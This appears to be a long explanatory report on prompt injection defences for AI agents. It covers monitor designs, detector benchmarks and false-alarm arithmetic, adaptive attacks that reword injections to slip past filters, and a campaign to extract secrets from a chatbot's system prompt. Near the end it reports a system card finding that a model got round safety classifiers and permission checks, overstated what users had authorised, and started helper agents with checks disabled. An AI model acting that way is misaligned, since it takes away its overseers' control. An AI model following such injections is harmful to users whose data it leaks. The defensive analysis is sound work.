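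Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that one simple rule meets this standard. Before the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could use, and it never gives them back. If the monitor waits until the agent has read both the email and a secret, an injected call can run before the tools are withdrawn.

The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages, and that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted. The last assumption excludes ordinary agents, which choose each call as they go. To get the guarantee, an operator would have to redesign the office assistant to fix its plan first.

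The operator would also have to give up some of what the assistant can do. The assistant could email the payroll total to the finance director before opening the supplier's message, but it could not send a reply afterwards. Asking the manager to approve the reply would restore that ability, as long as she approved the exact text. If she approved only the use of email, the assistant could send an injected message under her approval, and the monitor would then block the reply she had meant to send.

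## Tests of injection detectors on fixed attacks

Theoretical results don't rule out a detector that catches most crude injections. In 2026 several researchers tested available detectors on fixed collections of attacks to measure how many they catch. A detector can catch nearly every attack in one collection and almost none in another, mostly because of the kind of text its developers trained it on.

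### How a detector works

Most detectors are small language models trained on thousands of texts labelled as injections or harmless. A detector gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses, often 0.5.

*RAISED* (2026) describes an agent harness that sends each new tool output to Prompt Guard 2, the detector in Meta's LlamaFirewall, before the model receives it. If the detector flags the output, the harness replaces all of it with a notice that it has omitted the data. A false alarm on the supplier's email would therefore leave the office assistant with nothing to reply to.

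Some tools match text against a list of known phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports tests that the developer of one such tool ran on three outside datasets. The tool caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell a model to drop its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler injections planted in other content. An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. Researchers call this model a judge and often use the probability it assigns to answering "yes" as the score.

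### Why small false-positive rates matter

Researchers test a detector by running it on labelled texts and counting missed attacks and false positives. Both error rates depend on the detector's threshold, so a fair comparison fixes one of them. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argued for fixing the false-positive rate at a very low level, because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks. When they allowed one false positive per 1,000 harmless texts, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of injections. Their own detector, trained on other texts from the same benchmark, caught 65.3%.

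Many later studies allow a false-positive rate of 1%, which is still high for an agent. Suppose a task involves 20 tool outputs and a single flag stops it. If errors are independent, the detector would stop 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless tasks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would stop about 2%.

The earlier example assumed one injection in 1,000 emails, and rarer injections make the balance of false and real alarms much worse. Suppose one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 82% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 outputs it will flag, on average, 0.82 injections and about 100 harmless outputs:

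0.82 / (0.82 + 100) ≈ 0.8%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A person who has to review them will probably soon start to wave them through.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between agents. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data from the AI company Perplexity, starting with 1.09 million web pages that a classifier or keyword rules had flagged as suspicious while a browser agent was reading them. Three large models then voted on each page and confirmed an injection in 5.3% of the pages.

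### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Teams often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors and two judges to see whether those scores predict how a detector will behave inside an agent.

To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks that lists the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attacks, which gave 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. Liu then planted AgentDojo's own attacks wherever the benchmark allows them, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected. Searching for the attack text instead would have missed many injections and labelled them harmless, because AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text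 when it formats an output.

Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added some to product names, which a third-party seller could plausibly write. The third test set was BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

The second column of the table below gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which a detector would flag at least one output at its default threshold. The last three columns give the share of injections caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

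| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
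| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard, a detector from 2025, came first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu cites a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai that used part of BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. An operator who relied on that comparison could have chosen a detector that misses 98% of AgentDojo's injections when false alarms are kept to a tolerable rate.

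A detector's detection rate on one agent benchmark also poorly predicted its rate on the other. Prismor's rate was 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron's was 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. Liu measured how well the detector rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

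False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench as well (Kendall's τ of 0.67). These harmless outputs contained no instructions. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password, and PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to the tool's short confirmation that it had updated the password.

Tests on ordinary prose do not reveal how often detectors flag harmless tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Formatting causes some of the false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. Even without the field names, it caught only 3.0% of injections when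 its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate.

These figures can also be used to check the assumption that errors are independent. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs each, and ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard both flag around 30% of harmless outputs. If those errors were independent, each detector would stop just over 70% of tasks. In the tests, ProtectAI v2 stopped 69.1% and PIGuard stopped 59.8%. The assumption is a reasonable guide, but it can overestimate the share of tasks stopped when false alarms cluster in the same tasks.

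An operator can easily measure a detector's false alarms by running an agent's own harmless tool outputs through it. Measuring how many attacks it catches is harder, because the test attacks must resemble the ones the agent will face.

### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar text

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for overlap with the benchmarks. The data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with the surrounding emails, tables and code answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. None of the test half appeared in the data, so PIGuard's 95.1% comes from attacks it was not trained on. But the same people wrote both halves and inserted the attacks into the same kinds of document, so the test was still easy.

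Training on the wording of an attack didn't help PIGuard detect it in a new setting. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Inside τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs carrying those 53 attacks and 55.8% of outputs carrying the other nine.

Horizon-Labs is nearly the reverse case. Liu searched the five public datasets in its training data that contain planted instructions and found no attack text from BIPIA or either agent test. The training data did resemble the agent tests in form, because the developers had used instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. The evidence is consistent with this, but only these two detectors had enough public training data to check, and the search would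 have missed paraphrased attacks.

Larger experiments gave similar results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from training and tested on it.

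Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could often label a text correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Seven standard methods for discouraging such shortcuts failed to close the gap.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, withheld types of attack from training instead of datasets. A classifier scored 100% on a random sample of synthetic prompts resembling its training data. A classifier of the same design scored 75.5% on a test consisting mostly of three types of attack absent from training: encoded attacks, attacks split into pieces, and attacks in other languages.

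Training on new examples can repair such a gap quickly, but it can also make the detector flag harmless text. When Akhi added 24 encoded or split attacks to the training data, accuracy on a mix of harmless prompts and the remaining attacks of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the added examples were all malicious, and the classifier came to treat encoding as a sign of attack. In a separate test with new encodings, its accuracy on harmless encoded text fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A vendor that quickly updates its detector after each new attack, without adding matching harmless examples, could cause the same problem.

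### Judges that know the task

If the theoretical argument about context is right, a detector should do better when it is given the user's request. Liu therefore gave the two judges both the request and the tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The judges caught 54–78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, which is better than most of the older detectors but not the best new ones. Both judges were small models by current standards, so a stronger model might do better.

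In the one case Liu tried, giving a small detector the user's request made it less accurate. The detector, Sheltron, accepts an extra piece of trusted text, and Liu used that input for the request. Detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the share of harmless outputs flagged at the default threshold rose from 10.6% to 26.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it for it.

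The judges' results also depended on the attacker's goal. BIPIA includes instructions that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by making it reply in code. The Qwen judge caught 1% of these, but 61–69% of attacks involving code. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions that change answers, but only 16% of one group of code attacks.

Almost every detector missed most of BIPIA's task-irrelevant injections, which ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught 20% or less. These low detection rates partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left out BIPIA instructions such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. A company worried about stolen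 salary lists might agree, so whether the misses matter depends on what the detector is for.

A judge might catch more injections if its prompt asked a broader question. The prompt in *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor built around a judge, includes unrelated requests and changes to the output in what counts as an injection. Liu expects that such a prompt would also raise more false alarms, but did not measure this. Fomin's experiments suggest that the increase could be large. Changing only the wording of a judge's prompt raised detection of indirect injections from 11% to 93%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

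### Harmless text about security

People who write about attacks use the same words as attackers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested how detectors treat such text. They trained three detectors and measured them first with the F1 score, a common summary of accuracy:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is precision, the share of flagged texts that are injections, and *R* is the true-positive rate. F1 is 1 when a detector makes no errors, and a low value of either *P* or *R* lowers it.

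The best of the three detectors reached an F1 of 0.988. Shire and Kim then gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen for mentioning security, system prompts or similar subjects. It flagged 31.4% of them. A simpler detector, whose workings are easier to inspect, gave a score of 0.717 to a request to explain why a particular attack phrase is risky.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged no more than 10% of these prompts, but found none for any of the three detectors. The best detector still flagged 22.6% on average at its most favourable setting. Many of its false alarms scored above 0.9, which is above many thresholds an operator might choose, so a threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let through many attacks.

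More training helped only with text similar to the training data, much as it had for Akhi. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts to the training data that they had written to resemble attacks. The false alarm rate on other prompts they had written fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on prompts from the public collections fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

Most agents rarely read about prompt injection, and the same detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. The office assistant might therefore rarely run into this problem, while an assistant for a company's security team would run into it constantly. The F1 score is also misleading for a more general reason, which is that slightly over half of the test texts were injections, and this keeps precision high. Shire and Kim calculate that if one text in 1,000 were an injection, only 7% of this detector's alarms would be real.

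### High confidence in wrong answers

If a detector's scores were reliable probabilities, an operator could block texts with high scores, allow those with low scores and send only the uncertain ones to a person or a larger model. The detector would have to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of texts with a score of 0.9 are injections, and likewise for other scores.

Biswas tested the calibration of ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 in June 2026. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate on simple standalone prompts, then kept it fixed while changing the attacks. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors did well on jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules) and badly on documents containing instructions that changed the form of the model's output. They gave the attacks they missed an average probability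 of at least 99% of being harmless.

That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because the method nearly guarantees it. The thresholds were 0.028 or lower, so any attack that a detector missed must have scored below 0.028. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used a threshold of 0.5. Missed attacks could have scored anywhere up to 0.5, but those that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed averaged only 0.01.

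A standard calibration check can hide a detector's poor calibration on attacks. In one of Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062 across all texts, which looks fairly good, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test contained 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks, so the good results on harmless documents dominated the average.

Biswas ran the document injections against two small language models with no other defence, and about two in five succeeded. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, the attacks the detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught, so the misses were not just weak attacks that would have failed anyway.

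Lan and colleagues at eBay also tried rescaling the detectors' scores. This made the detectors less overconfident but caught none of the attacks they had missed, because every text kept its rank and stayed on the same side of the 0.5 threshold. They also tried sending uncertain cases to GPT-5.5. To bring missed attacks below 1%, the system had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to GPT-5.5, and it still blocked over 40% of harmless inputs.

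The test was unusually harsh because attacks made up 88% of the inputs, and most came from BIPIA, including the kinds of instruction that many detectors ignore. The researchers had also set GPT-5.5 to be extremely suspicious, so it had flagged 98.6% of harmless texts in an earlier trial. The escalation figures are therefore a poor guide to normal traffic, but they show that a second check can't make up for a detector's misses when those misses look just like safe text.

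### The best results so far

The newest detectors perform much better. At their default thresholds, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs on both of Liu's agent benchmarks. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, each caught over 70% of the injections on AgentDojo and over 90% on τ-bench. An operator who installs one can expect it to stop most known attacks of these kinds, with few interruptions and no changes to the agent.

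This is slightly less impressive for two reasons. Liu measured the false alarms and the catch rates at different thresholds, so an operator may not get both figures at once. Small false-alarm rates also add up over long tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs on τ-bench, where tasks are short. At that rate, if errors were independent, false alarms would stop about 13% of tasks with 20 outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

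Chen and colleagues got even better results on web pages. Their benchmark contains 32,187 injections that Perplexity's browser agent came across on live sites, and pairs each attacked page with a clean copy. A small detector trained on part of this collection caught about 98% of the injections in the rest and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without that training, caught about 97% but flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4% of clean pages.

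Training on the right kind of text can thus make a small detector better than a much larger general-purpose model. The advantage again depends on the format of the text. The 1.35% figure is for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. When Chen and colleagues converted the same pages to Markdown, the small detector flagged 7.4% of the clean ones.

### Why the catch rates are upper bounds

All these detection rates come from attacks written before the test and not revised. Liu calls the rates upper bounds, because an attacker who knows the detector can adapt to it and would lower them all. The false-alarm rates are safer to rely on, since they do not depend on the attacker. Liu chose each 1% threshold and measured it on the same harmless texts, which favours the detectors a little, because an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic.

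AgentDojo's attacks are also fairly blunt. A typical one either orders the model to ignore its previous instructions or is introduced as an important message. The email in which the supplier asks for the salary list "for vendor reconciliation" does neither. It might well get past Liu's judges too, because they are prompted to answer "no" to ordinary requests between people. The EchoLeak email, which addressed its instructions to a human reader, was written to look like such a request.

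Even attacks from live websites are a biased sample. Chen and colleagues collected injections only from pages that a classifier or keyword rule had flagged. Their benchmark therefore excludes any injection that both missed, and its results can't be used to estimate how common such injections are.

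## Tests against adapting attackers, and developers' own figures

The attacks in those collections stayed the same whichever detector they faced. An adaptive test copies a real attacker, who can try an injection, see what happens, reword it and try again. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants text where a working agent will read it, observes the agent's behaviour from start to finish, and keeps revising the text. This attacker knows how the defence works but cannot see inside the model.

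Even an adaptive test can overstate how well a detector works if the attacker gives up early. Four of the six attack methods that He and colleagues used had limits of 80 to 260 tries per case, and someone who wants a company's payroll might make thousands. The attack success rate in an adaptive test is therefore a minimum for what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

An outsider who emails the office assistant will rarely see what it did with the message, so refining the attack on the live system would be slow. But the outsider could buy the same product and practice the attack on it, much as Aim Labs spent three months studying Copilot. Results from tests with adapting attackers are therefore most relevant to widely sold products. A company with an unusual private set-up may be somewhat safer because attackers get little feedback, though none of these studies measured how much safer.

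Defences can perform much worse against adapting attackers than in their developers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past twelve published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. For most of the twelve, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Detectors before and after the attacker adapts

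He et al. compared seven defences on AgentDojo. The fixed test used five types of ready-made attack on 420 cases, and the adaptive test used six automated methods on 40 cases. For each defence, they took the most successful attack from each test. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks rose from 21.7% in the fixed test to 41.8% in the adaptive test. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 12.4% to 23.9%.

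Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 cases would have taken too many resources, so the researchers picked 40 in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. As a rough check, the highest rate for undefended Qwen3-4B rose by about 11 points between the two tests, compared with 20 points for the average defence on that model.

The average over all attacks gives a clearer picture than the single worst attack:

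| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The undefended models did about equally badly in both tests, so the choice of cases probably explains little of the change in the other rows. PIGuard stopped about nine in ten of the fixed attacks that would have succeeded on Qwen3-4B, but it gave no measurable protection against adaptive attacks on either model. Adaptive attacks succeeded slightly more often with PIGuard than with no defence, but each adaptive figure comes from only 240 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

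Even in the fixed test, the detectors interfered with the user's task. With Prompt Guard installed, the Qwen agent completed it in 25.5% of attacked runs, compared with 44.5% without the filter. The filter probably removed data the agent needed along with the injection.

MetaSecAlign and RETA train the model itself rather than adding a filter. MetaSecAlign teaches it to give less weight to instructions in tool outputs. RETA, developed by He and colleagues, teaches it to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. They argue that a detector judges text the attacker controls, so the attacker can keep the goal and change the wording. The user's request stays the same however often the attacker rewrites that text. This is the earlier theoretical point about context, which now has some experimental support.

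When the researchers trained a version of the defence only on fixed attacks, the strongest adaptive method they tried against it succeeded in 50% of cases. Training on varied attacks generated by a simulated attacker cut this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning step cut it to 7.5%.

RETA still needs an outside test, because its developers chose the attacks and the 7.5% figure represents three of 40 cases. RETA also more than doubled the average time per task. Sometimes the model refused to use outside data that the task required. In some successful attacks, its reasoning correctly identified an instruction as untrustworthy, but it carried out the instruction anyway.

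### Larger models as filters

Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small classifiers, so a larger model might be harder to fool. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested one such filter, PromptArmor, on AgentDojo. PromptArmor, which shares its name with the company that reported the Rovo leak, uses a language model to find injections in incoming data. In this test, the filter and the agent both ran on Qwen3-32B.

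The filter, whose judge was as capable as the model it guarded, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 46.8% to 25.9%. The researchers then had another language model repeatedly rewrite the injections to try to beat the filter. These attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time without the filter and 65.9% with it, so the filter's benefit shrank from 20.9 percentage points to 6.4.

Kang and colleagues proposed a different defence, IntentGuard, which makes the agent's model list the instructions it intends to follow. Ordinary software then traces each instruction to its source in the context. If a source is untrusted, the software either asks the user, or masks that passage and reruns the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time and the rewritten ones 9.2%, and the defence raised no false alarms on clean tasks. Results on a second model, gpt-oss-20B, were similar.

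IntentGuard depends on the model listing its intentions honestly and completely. Under adaptive attack, the model carried out 10.9% of the instructions in the test without having listed them. The defence also treats every instruction in outside data as hostile, so the accounts manager would have to mark a colleague's email as trusted if she wanted the assistant to work through a to-do list in it. If the assistant attached the payroll file on its own initiative, there would be no planted instruction for IntentGuard to trace.

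### A detector that held, and how hard its developers pushed

Some detectors have done well under adaptive attack. For *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it reads a text. The idea is that a model trained to follow instructions must represent internally whether it is reading one. In ordinary tests, PIShield missed 1.4% of injections on average and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts.

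The researchers then assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the classifier. They used an optimiser to alter each injection so that the classifier would score it as harmless but the target model would still give the attacker's chosen answer. PIShield missed 2% of these injections in one of four test sets and none in the other three.

Few real attackers would have that much access, so the test was severe in this respect, but its search was fairly weak. It used one optimiser, GCG, which adjusts individual tokens, and ran it for 100 steps on 100 samples per set. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of optimiser matters a great deal. GCG succeeded against PromptArmor in 27.8% of attempts, barely more than the standard attacks, while the rewriting model succeeded in 65.9%. Anyone who had tested PromptArmor with GCG alone would have concluded that it resisted adapting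 attackers well.

Zou and colleagues also did not report how often the altered injections still worked on the target model. They suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because wording that steers the model also reveals the injection. That may be true, but an optimiser that failed to find good attacks would have produced the same miss rates. Fomin's classifiers, which also read activations, lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets even without an attacker adapting to them. PIShield is worth a stronger test, ideally by people who did not design it.

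### An output check that leaked nothing

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran much longer campaigns. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model): an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second language model attacked the chatbot in rounds of ten messages, received scores for the replies, and based each new round on what had worked. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks.

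Every defence tested alone eventually suffered a near-total leak, except for a check on outputs:

| Defence | Round of the near-total leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages with pattern matching and a classifier | 39 |
| Rules telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
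| Output check | None in 500 rounds |

The defence most like an AI firewall, which screens incoming messages, failed first. Deep and colleagues report only one extended campaign for each defence that failed, so the order could easily change in a repeat. How suddenly the defences failed is more informative. Scores, on a scale where each complete secret counts for 0.30 and full disclosure for 1, typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. After 25 rounds, all five defences had leaked something, and their worst scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.7. The defence that lasted longest had leaked in only 0.4% of attacks. A developer who stopped after 250 attacks would have thought most of these defences strong.

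The output check ran in ordinary application code outside the model. It compared each reply with the system prompt and blocked any reply that contained a piece of it. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the configurations that included this check. (They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the smaller figure may cover only one of the two configurations.)

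Both the check and the scoring looked for exact matches. A reply counted as a leak if it contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. The check therefore blocked almost exactly the replies that would have counted as leaks, which makes a result of zero much less surprising. If the chatbot had paraphrased its instructions or written a secret in code, both would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. In tests of other defences, the attacker also learned things from how the chatbot's refusals varied, which exact matching would miss because no secret appeared in the replies.

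The result shows that an attacker couldn't use persuasion to change the check's decision, because the code compares text without interpreting it. This is an advantage over a judge. However, the result doesn't rule out that the chatbot revealed its secrets in another form.

The output check was also not quite as exceptional as the headline result suggests, because the other defences, which had failed separately, did much better together. When the researchers combined them all and left out the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, with a worst score of 0.10. That is too low for a complete secret, so this combination never gave one away either, at least in a form that the scoring could detect.

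The experiment also leaves out the main concern with agents, since the chatbot had no tools and all the attacks came from its user. To protect the office assistant, a developer would have to run the check on outgoing emails as well as on replies to the manager. The check would then catch a salary list copied word for word, but miss the same salaries rounded to the nearest thousand, or a one-word answer that reveals something about the payroll total. It would also block the authorised email to the finance director unless it took the recipient into account. An exact match works best for something like a password, which the assistant should never send to anyone, unlike the payroll total, which it may send to certain people.

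Deep and colleagues also attacked three models that had their default safety settings but no added defence. All three leaked every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. The researchers attribute the delay to Claude's greater resistance, but each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a worse attacker.

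Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. That is a reason for caution about the advice to buy such tests, but it has little bearing on whether the defences broke.

### Developers' own attack rates

The academic studies mostly used small or older models. Developers can test their newest models together with the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic publishes attack success rates with and without its added safeguards, which makes it possible to see what the safeguards contribute:

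| Model and task | Measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser extension | Share of attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome, in which an automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work. Anthropic tested four models with an older set of safeguards and an improved one. The older set reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set cut the rate by at least 80% for every model. The figures cover all the safeguards together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a detector.

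The second row comes from VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts without any safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. An attack success rate therefore applies to a model doing a particular kind of task, and a company can't assume that a rate measured on coding will hold for email.

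The third row comes from the card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% figure applies when the model reasons at length before acting, and that without this reasoning, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 without safeguards come from different tests, so the far higher rate for Opus 4.8 doesn't necessarily mean it is easier to attack. On the newer test, the earlier Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7%, so the models were probably improving while the attacks got harder.

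The number of attempts can change the picture completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan that can be compared with this formula's predictions. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, while Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

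The formula fits well at first and then overestimates, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. The average therefore doesn't show operators what they most need to know, which is whether their own task is in the weak group. A rate of 63% is still high when an attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost.

Later models did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on the browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and that bound applies only to the attacker tested. The headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved therefore goes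 beyond these results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test. These results don't include the safeguards Anthropic adds in production. The card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as Anthropic's most robust to that date on an external test of indirect injection. It also reports two findings that an injection rate would not capture. The model accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the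 user had authorised. The card says the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, which are scope violations without an attacker. Together with a few cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks disabled, they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with these. According to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 card, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in one section, which tests known attacks against connectors (the links between the model and outside services). That test is fixed, but OpenAI also runs adaptive tests internally. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success, to find injections that unfold over many steps. When it finds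 a new type, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve its monitoring. This should make the agent safer, but a list of repaired weaknesses doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

All these developers choose the attacker, the tasks and the stopping point for their own tests. Comparisons within one test, such as the same model with and without safeguards, are more trustworthy than the absolute rates because most of those choices affect both results. Gray Swan's results carry extra weight because they come from outside the developer, and an outside test of RETA or PIShield would too.

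### How much to rely on filters

Microsoft uses its injection classifier as one layer among several. The argument for this design is that each layer has to catch only some of what the others miss. Deep and colleagues' results support it, since their combined defences kept leaks small although each had failed alone. But EchoLeak shows that an attacker who studies the whole system can look for one message that passes every layer, so the layers' failures are not independent.

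Red Hat, which sells business software, gives filters a smaller role. Its *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares them to web application firewalls, which screen traffic to websites. Those firewalls are useful for covering holes in an application that nobody can properly secure, but they are "at best a safety net" for known attacks. Red Hat asks why someone who can trick the model could not also trick the model that filters its input. It adds that thorough filtering requires many checks, because an agent exchanges text with data stores, other models and other agents, and each connection needs its own.

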